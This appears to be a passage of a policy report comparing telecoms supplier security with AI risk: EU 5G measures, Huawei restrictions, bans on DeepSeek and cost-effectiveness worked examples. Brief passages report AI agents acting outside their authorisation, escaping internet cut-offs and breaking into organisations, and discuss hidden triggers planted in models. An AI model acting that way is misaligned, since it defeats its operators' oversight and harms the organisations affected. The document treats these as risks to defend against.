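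They list 15 process measures, including registration of new models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a national AI institute. They also want courts to be able to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Otherwise, companies have a reason to keep poor records, because lawyers advise them that an engineer's written warning may later help someone sue.

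Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a model practically negligible compared with the dangers of AI. That may be true for a large developer, but 15 separate duties could be a real burden for a small one. Critics also worry that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that a democracy should not protect itself from information, and that legislators would still have to decide whether to pass such laws.

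The two sides have moved closer together. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to encourage testing before release, collect reports of harm and protect outside researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor call for "evidence-seeking policies". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that governments can greatly help researchers by creating ways for frontier developers to report evidence.

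Bengio and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement as an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report deliberately recommends no specific policy. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. People who disagree about regulation can therefore work together on a common account of the evidence, though the report does not necessarily represent each contributor's views.

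Governments have already accepted telecoms rules based on potential harm. An official who supported removing Huawei's equipment cannot consistently demand a documented disaster before restricting an AI supplier in the same position. The official can still demand a specific explanation of how the harm would occur and evidence that a milder measure would fail.

### Have speculative risks lowered safety standards in defence?

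In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argue that attention to possible future harm has made a present harm worse. They say AI companies and some AI-safety groups have used speculative dangers and the idea of an arms race with China to justify rushing unreliable models into military systems.

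They take their standard from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks but let others decide how much risk the public should accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly equal to the everyday risks people accept.

Safety engineers turn such limits into targets for particular equipment. On one standard scale, a safety function at the lowest level can fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, while one at the highest level can fail no more than 0.01 per cent of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers instead test a model's general abilities, without a numerical limit or a specific use in mind. They point out that an aircraft regulator would not approve a "generic" vehicle, because what counts as safe depends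 on where and how people will use it.

They give the example of Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to evaluate AI models for defence. Instead of following the usual military safety procedures, the task force tested what the models could do. The Pentagon then created a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, had said that commercial models were not recommended for operational use.

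Khlaaf and Myers West have stronger evidence that standards changed than that talk of catastrophe caused the change. Commercial pressure and fear of China could have caused it on their own. Many people who worry about human extinction also want the armed forces to adopt AI more slowly. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and Anthropic, which often warns about future AI, wanted to keep some. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly answer that Anthropic had been supplying defence and intelligence agencies since 2024.

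This argument also applies to officials who want to adopt AI faster. Being overtaken by China is a projected harm, just as losing control of AI is. An official who cites it to justify skipping a safety test should say how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much skipping the test would help prevent it. Otherwise, officials could use the unmeasured risk of falling behind to dismiss any failure documented in testing.

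### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

A common objection to discussing existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, is that it distracts from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. They can, but money a government spends on one risk is not available for the other.

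*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

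The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction, as people in the second study who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the greater chance of a false positive when testing many hypotheses. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. On balance, the experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on individuals.

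But participants read five headlines once, whereas officials may hear the same warnings for years. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly without choosing between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

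*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk. But attention to those problems might have grown faster without that discussion, and nobody can observe this directly.

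Warnings of extinction may also be less persuasive than their critics fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme that mobilised people least in every demographic group. Messages about risks to jobs and children worked best.

None of these studies covers telecoms security. A government could test for distraction there by checking whether it moved staff or money from telecoms to AI after a prominent warning, and whether known flaws then took longer to fix. In the example, a treasury that moves all its money to AI loses 7 units a year if the low estimate is right.

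### Which forecasts have come true?

If earlier warnings about AI had mostly failed, an assessor would have reason to discount new ones. Few of the earlier warnings gave a date or a probability, so the assessor can only sort them roughly. The table includes one telecoms forecast for comparison.

| Forecast | Position in November 2026 | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help attackers break into real organisations | Documented, including the South Korean bank breaches | How much AI added |
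| AI agents will act outside their authorisation | Documented, mostly during tests | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model | Demonstrated by researchers | Whether any company has sold such a model |
| AI will help beginners make biological weapons | No significant effect in the trial of mid-2025 models | Newer models and trained scientists |
| AI will cause mass casualties | Still projected | Whether and how it could happen |
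| Automated flaw-finding will favour defenders (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Undecided; both now say AI might upset the balance | How quickly defenders repair what they find |
| A foreign state will order a telecoms supplier to sabotage a network | Still projected | Whether the state would wait for a war |

Forecasts of AI's abilities have been more accurate than forecasts of great damage. An assessor therefore has reason to take the next warning about a new ability seriously, but much less reason to believe that the ability will cause a disaster. For example, we can infer little from the break-in at Hugging Face about whether an agent could shut down a country's phone network.

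Some of the sceptics' claims have held up better than others, too. In 2024 Casado described the debate about AI's marginal risks as still largely hypothetical, which is no longer true of cyber attacks. Members of Congress wrote that year that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and they could still say so today.

Clear failures are harder to find, partly because a forecast without a date can't be proven wrong. People can keep warning for decades that "AI may soon help terrorists." Even the trial with laboratory beginners doesn't count against a forecast about the models of 2030.

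Assessors can build a better record by asking forecasters for a probability and a deadline. They can then score the answers with the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a sceptic gave a 5 per cent chance, and a worried forecaster 60 per cent, that an AI agent would break into an outside organisation by the end of 2026. If one did, the sceptic would score 0.95², or 0.90, and the worried forecaster 0.4², or 0.16. If they also gave 1 and 30 per cent to a deadly AI-assisted biological attack by the same date, and none occurred, they would score 0.0001 and 0.09.

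The worried forecaster would have the better overall score, but two questions are far too few to show who has better judgement. An assessor would need dozens of questions, on telecoms as well as AI, before using the scores to decide whose estimates to give more weight.

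## Choose a response and check the assessment

To decide where to spend its next pound, a treasury needs to know how much risk each measure would remove and what the measure would cost. Even a reliable estimate of which risk is larger is not enough to make that decision.

Suppose attacks on telecoms cost a country an average of £120 million a year, and break-ins by AI agents cost £40 million. The country has already fixed its easiest telecoms problems, so another £10 million would remove only 5 per cent of the telecoms risk, or £6 million a year. The same sum spent on limiting what AI agents can access would remove 40 per cent of the AI risk, or £16 million a year. The country should therefore fund the AI measure first, even though telecoms is the larger risk. If a second £10 million for AI would remove only £4 million a year, it should spend that money on telecoms instead.

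Measures can also overlap. If two independent measures would each halve a risk, using both leaves a quarter of it. An official who adds up the risk reductions each department promises will overstate the total.

The EU's 5G toolbox, *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2020), uses a rougher version of this method. It compares the original risk with the risk that would remain after each measure, and rates the measure's effectiveness from low to very high. It also gives the measure's likely costs, economic effects and time to implement. A government chooses its most serious risks, looks for gaps in its existing defences, and picks the measures that would best fill them. But the toolbox doesn't divide effectiveness by cost, even though a cheap measure rated medium may be better value than an expensive one rated very high.

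### How governments used the EU toolbox

The toolbox has eight strategic measures, such as restricting high-risk suppliers, and 11 technical ones, such as strict access controls. According to the toolbox, technical measures alone cannot deal with interference by a foreign state or dependence on a supplier.

The measures were voluntary, and the European Commission said in 2020 that they targeted no particular supplier or country. By January 2026, fewer than half of EU countries had used them to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, according to AFP figures in Demokraatti's *Kyberturvallisuus kiristyy EU:ssa* (2026). The countries that acted used different legal tools. *Одна мета* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, reports that Germany agreed separate deadlines for different network functions, France requires authorisation, Sweden sets conditions in frequency licences, and Italy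 reviews contracts.

Countries also face very different costs. Chinese equipment makes up an estimated 59 per cent of Germany's 5G networks, 67 per cent of Austria's and all of Cyprus's, according to Portfolio's *Brüsszel a gyökerestül tépné ki a rendszerbe ültetett szivárgási kockázatot* (2026). The Austrian operator Drei told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that a large-scale replacement would cost it several hundred million euros (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026).

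Estimates of the cost of removal across the EU vary widely. Portfolio gives the Commission's figure as €3 billion to €4 billion, while the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, says up to €40 billion. *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the GSMA figure as four times what Brussels had admitted, which implies a Commission figure of about €10 billion. The two versions of the Commission's figure would roughly agree if €3 billion to €4 billion were the annual cost of a three-year phase-out. If removal would prevent €10 billion of expected losses, it would be worth doing for €4 billion but not for €40 billion, so officials need to establish the cost as well as the risk.

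The state may have to bear some of that cost. In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the government to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million, holding that the removal of Huawei equipment from the company's network went beyond regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*).

### The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed making supplier restrictions compulsory. Its revised Cybersecurity Act would cover fixed and satellite networks as well as mobile ones, and other critical sectors such as energy and transport. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers.

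The most disputed part would have let the Commission designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*, this would have automatically excluded those suppliers from EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts. Huawei objected to exclusion by country of origin "rather than factual evidence and technical standards", according to The Independent's *EU plans phase out of high risk telecom suppliers*.

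EU governments broadly supported the bill's aims but questioned its method. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) records that they wanted a clearer procedure for identifying high-risk suppliers, and that several asked whether the EU had the legal power to act. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that in September the governments proposed a more flexible deadline that would depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

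In late November the governments dropped the power to designate countries, reportedly because they feared Chinese trade retaliation. Regulators could still ban individual companies' equipment, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. The bill has not yet become law, so none of its restrictions is in force.

The change may matter less to Huawei than to smaller Chinese suppliers. Officials have studied Huawei for years and could probably make a case against it by name, but they would now need to examine each lesser-known company separately.

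A pending court case could also limit what governments may do. In March Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, gave her opinion on Estonia's rules for 5G equipment. According to Jones Day's *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures* (2026), she said that a government cannot rely on "general suspicion" based only on where a manufacturer comes from, and must assess the particular equipment and link the risk to the manufacturer's home state. Her opinion is not binding. A Romanian court has suspended Huawei's case against the Romanian state until the EU court rules (Moise, *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*, 2026).

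### The Covered List and restrictions on Chinese AI

The United States restricts telecoms suppliers partly through the Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes the list based on decisions by Congress or national security agencies. The first edition, in March 2021, named Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers. Carriers cannot spend certain federal subsidies on listed products, and in November 2022 the FCC decided to stop authorising new equipment on the list.

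That last power works because most radio equipment needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can sell it in the US. A downloaded AI model needs no such authorisation. The FCC has put software on the list, including the Russian company Kaspersky's security products in 2022, but listing a model would not stop a company from downloading it.

Governments have restricted Chinese AI through other laws. The main target has been DeepSeek.

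| Government | Restriction | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection law |
| Taiwan, early 2025 | Barred public bodies from using DeepSeek | Government information-security rules |
| Australia, February 2025 | Banned DeepSeek from federal government systems and devices | Protective security rules for government bodies |
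| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app for about two months at the regulator's request | Data protection law |
| Czechia, July 2025 | Banned DeepSeek's products from public administration | Government decision after a warning under the cybersecurity act |
| United States, July 2026 | Ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and others that use its technology | Homeland Security's authority over those agencies |

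None of these restrictions is based on a telecoms law. The Czech case comes closest, because the country's cyber agency had issued the same type of warning about Huawei and ZTE in 2018. The American supply-chain statute that the Pentagon used against Anthropic also covers telecoms equipment, but it is a procurement law.

Most of the restrictions apply to government bodies or to DeepSeek's hosted service. The Czech warning exempts the company's open models if users run them locally without any contact with its servers, so it does not address behaviour trained into the weights.

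### What the telecoms remedies would do for AI

A remedy that works against an untrusted supplier may do nothing about a stolen model or a runaway agent. The table rates six telecoms remedies for each role an AI system can have.

| Remedy | Untrusted supplier | Stolen asset | Attacker's tool | Unauthorised action | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier exclusion | Strong for hosted models; weaker for copies already in use | None | Almost none | Little | May make it worse |
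| Limits on sensitive functions | Strong | Some, around the servers that hold the weights | Some | Strong | Some |
| Several suppliers | Little; may increase exposure | None | None | None | Strong if they can't all fail together |
| Security duties | Some | Strong if developers are covered | Strong | Strong if developers are covered | Some, through backup plans |
| Inspection | Some | Some | Little | Some | Little |
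| Incident reporting | Some | Some | Some; warns other targets | Strong as a source of evidence | Some |

Excluding a supplier stops an organisation from sending it data and receiving its updates. To exclude an open-weight model, the organisation must also find copies of it inside other companies' products. Exclusion has almost no effect on attackers, because procurement rules don't limit which tools they use. The hacker in the South Korean bank cases used a Chinese tool and Chinese models that the banks had not bought. Clubic's *L’UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* reports that the FBI may have linked the same tool to a November attack on the European Commission. If so, banning Chinese suppliers from European networks would not have stopped the attacker from using it.

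A response can also be less strict than full exclusion. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said some suppliers might face only safeguards such as local data storage, according to TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’*. Local storage would make it harder for a foreign government to seize a hosted model's records, but it would not protect against a hidden trigger in the model.

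Of the telecoms measures, limits on sensitive functions transfer best to AI. The equivalent of guarding the network core would be to deny a model access to customer records, passwords and network settings unless its task required them. An operator could still summarise public reviews with a model it doesn't fully trust. These limits reduce the harm from a planted backdoor, an ordinary error and an agent that exceeds its authority, so the operator can apply them without first ranking those risks.

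Using several suppliers protects against an outage, but can make spying easier. Suppose an operator uses two models from different suppliers, and each has an independent 2 per cent yearly chance of failing for a day. If either model can do all the work and failures are equally likely on any day, the operator will almost never lose both on the same day. But if each model can read all the customer records and has an independent 2 per cent yearly chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. The operator should keep the second model ready without giving it live access to the records.

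The toolbox also advises operators to avoid depending on several suppliers with a similar risk profile. For AI, that would mean not relying only on providers subject to the same export rules.

Security duties on operators include installing fixes, controlling access and limiting what subcontractors can do. These help against any attacker, with or without AI. But the toolbox notes that EU telecoms law at the time placed no direct duties on equipment manufacturers. A similar gap would matter more for AI, because a duty that applied only to customers would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which their developer was still testing.

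Inspections become outdated much faster for AI. The Commission's proposal would normally give officials 12 months to develop a new certification scheme, according to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026). In about half that time, open-weight models could catch up with the hosted models that were available when work on the scheme began. A scheme could still certify how a developer protects its weights or controls updates, since those practices change less often than the models do. A certificate for a model should name the exact version and expire when the provider changes that version.

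Incident reports would supply the evidence that AI assessments most need. If only victims had to report, many cases would be missed because victims may not notice them. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, so developers should have to report too. The EU is still debating where reports should go. The Commission proposed one European entry point, whereas EU governments prefer national ones, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. National portals could work, but each incident would need a shared reference number so that reports from a developer and victims in three countries are not counted as four incidents.

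### Remedies that telecoms does not provide

Before a developer releases an AI model, testers have to check whether it could teach a user to do something harmful, such as break into a bank, which engineers don't check when they test a base station before installing it. Testers should measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed as well as whether it refuses harmful requests, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

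Such testing depends on access to the models. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to the growing abilities of frontier models. But Outsourcing Today's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* describes it as mostly recommendations, plus an attempt to negotiate early access to American models. A government that can test only what a foreign company chooses to share may miss the worst problems.

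Protecting the weights means preventing anyone, including the developer's own staff, from stealing the file. A developer can limit how many people have access, require two of them to approve any export, and restrict how fast data can leave the servers. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the outgoing connection carries at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy them over that connection, which gives the developer much longer to notice. This protection is pointless if the weights are already public, and it does not stop rivals from training a similar model on its answers.

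Limits on an agent need to work even if the agent tries to get round them. An operator can allow connections only to listed addresses, give the agent passwords that expire after each task, and require a person to approve payments or deletions. The operator should also keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet and they still got out, so one barrier is not enough. Two barriers that each fail 5 per cent of the time would both fail in 0.25 per cent of cases if they failed independently. But an agent that has learned to pass one may be better at passing the other, so the real figure is probably higher.

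### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who did not write the assessment should check it before anyone spends money on its conclusions. These seven errors are common and usually leave visible signs.

| Error | Sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Roles mixed | "AI" means a supplier in one sentence and a hacker's tool in the next, or the remedy would not stop the stated harm | Write a separate claim for each role |
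| Evidence held to different standards | One side needs a recorded attack, while the other needs only a test or forecast | Label the class of evidence and apply the same rule to both |
| Overlap counted twice | The same attack appears in both the telecoms and AI totals | Put the loss under one heading and subtract it from the other |
| Unequal time windows | Probabilities cover different periods or give no period | Convert them to the same period |
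| Nationality in place of a mechanism | The text names a country but not how anyone there could cause the harm | Name who could give the order and what access would let them carry it out |
| A worst case that nothing could refute | The author treats both evidence and a lack of evidence as support | State a finding that would lower the estimate |
| Old AI results taken as current | The text gives no model version or test date, or the developer has since replaced the model | Repeat the test or mark the result as historical |

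The reviewer can test whether an assessment relies on nationality by replacing "Chinese" with "Swedish". If the risk comes from an unpatched router, the argument still works because the country is irrelevant. If the argument no longer works, the author should identify the legal or political power that makes the country matter. Ćapeta would require a similar link between equipment, risk and state.

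An assessment can legitimately include a worst case such as wartime sabotage even if no attack has been recorded, but other findings could lower the estimate of harm. For example, an operator could show that its network runs for a month without the supplier and rejects any update that its own engineers have not signed. If an author says that even this evidence would not change the estimate, the reviewer should ask what the estimate depends on.

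The reviewer should also ask whether a milder measure would be enough. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, wants supply-chain restrictions only where existing EU rules cannot deal with a clearly identified risk. Its members have an interest in fewer restrictions, but a reviewer can reasonably ask whether any proposed ban meets the same test.

### Correcting a short assessment

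Suppose the security staff of a large mobile operator write this:

> AI is a greater danger to us than telecoms equipment. There is a 40 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in the next ten years, but only a 5 per cent chance that someone will sabotage our base stations this year. Attacks cost us £8 million a year, and AI-assisted attacks cost another £3 million. Nobody has found a backdoor in our Chinese base stations, so we can ignore that risk. Tests in 2025 showed that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, so our Chinese customer-service model is dangerous. It probably contains a hidden trigger, and our failure to find one shows how well its developer has hidden it. We should ban Chinese models and spend our whole £1 million security budget on AI.

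The first sentence mixes roles, because "AI" later refers to any serious incident, attackers' tools and a supplier's product. The two probabilities also cover different periods. A 40 per cent chance over ten years is about 5 per cent a year if the years are independent, the same as the figure for sabotage. Even then the comparison is poor, because "a serious AI incident" is too vague.

The operator's accounts show that the £8 million already includes the £3 million from AI-assisted attacks, so the total is £8 million, not £11 million. The staff dismiss the risk from the base stations because nobody has found a backdoor, but they condemn the AI model because of a 2025 test that may not have covered the version they use. They also assume the model has a trigger because of the country it comes from, and treat the failure to find one as further proof.

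A corrected version might read:

> We compared two supplier risks over the next 12 months. Our equipment maker could send an update that shuts down base stations, and we install its updates without checking them. We put the chance at 5 per cent and the loss at £20 million. A hidden trigger could make our customer-service model send out account records, because we let it connect to outside addresses. We put the chance at 1 per cent and the loss at £15 million. We have no recorded case of either, and both probabilities are guesses. Ordinary attacks, including those that use AI, cost us £8 million a year. We will test the current model for hijacking before we decide whether to keep it.

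The staff can now compare three measures.

| Measure | Cost | Expected saving in the first year | Saving per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the model's outside connections | £50,000 | £150,000 if the block always works | £3.00 |
| Fix known flaws, cutting ordinary losses by a fifth | £650,000 | £1.6 million | £2.46 |
| Test updates, halving the chance of a shutdown | £300,000 | £500,000 | £1.67 |

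The operator can afford all three. Under the first assessment, it would have spent the whole budget on AI, but under the corrected one it spends most of the money on known flaws that any attacker could use. If the budget fell to £700,000, the operator should leave out the update tests. The staff should also check how much that order depends on their guesses. If the chance of a bad update were 10 per cent instead of 5, testing updates would save £3.33 per pound spent and come first.

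### When to revise the assessment

An assessor should set a review date and list the events that would reopen the assessment sooner. The EU's cybersecurity agency assesses critical sectors every year, according to MLex's *EU critical sectors boost cybersecurity, some remain in risk zone* (2026). A year is also reasonable for telecoms equipment, since operators keep most of it for much longer. AI needs more frequent reviews. If open-weight models take about six months to match the best hosted ones, a review every three months gives the operator some chance to prepare.

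| Item | Routine review | Reopen immediately if |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Every year | The supplier's owner or legal duties change, sanctions interrupt its supplies, or investigators report a new way into similar equipment |
| Hosted model | Every three months | The provider changes the model, its terms or where it keeps data |
| Downloaded model | Every six months | The operator retrains it or connects it to tools, or researchers find a trigger |
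| AI agent | Every three months | It gets new tools or permissions, or acts outside its authorisation |

These review intervals are judgements, and a small operator may not have enough staff to meet them all. If so, it should first review the systems that can access customer records or switch off the network. Downloaded models can wait longer because they don't change, although attackers and inspection methods do.

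A legal change may be a reason to reconsider the response without changing the estimate of risk. EU governments dropped country designations because they feared retaliation, not because they had learned anything new about whether a Chinese supplier would sabotage a network. The final Cybersecurity Act and the judgment in the Estonian case will likewise affect what operators must do and what governments may order. New evidence about a supplier's access or a model's behaviour should change the estimate, whether up or down. For example, if an operator blocks an agent's outside connections and repeated tests fail to get data out, the assessor should lower the estimated risk and free some of the money for another measure.
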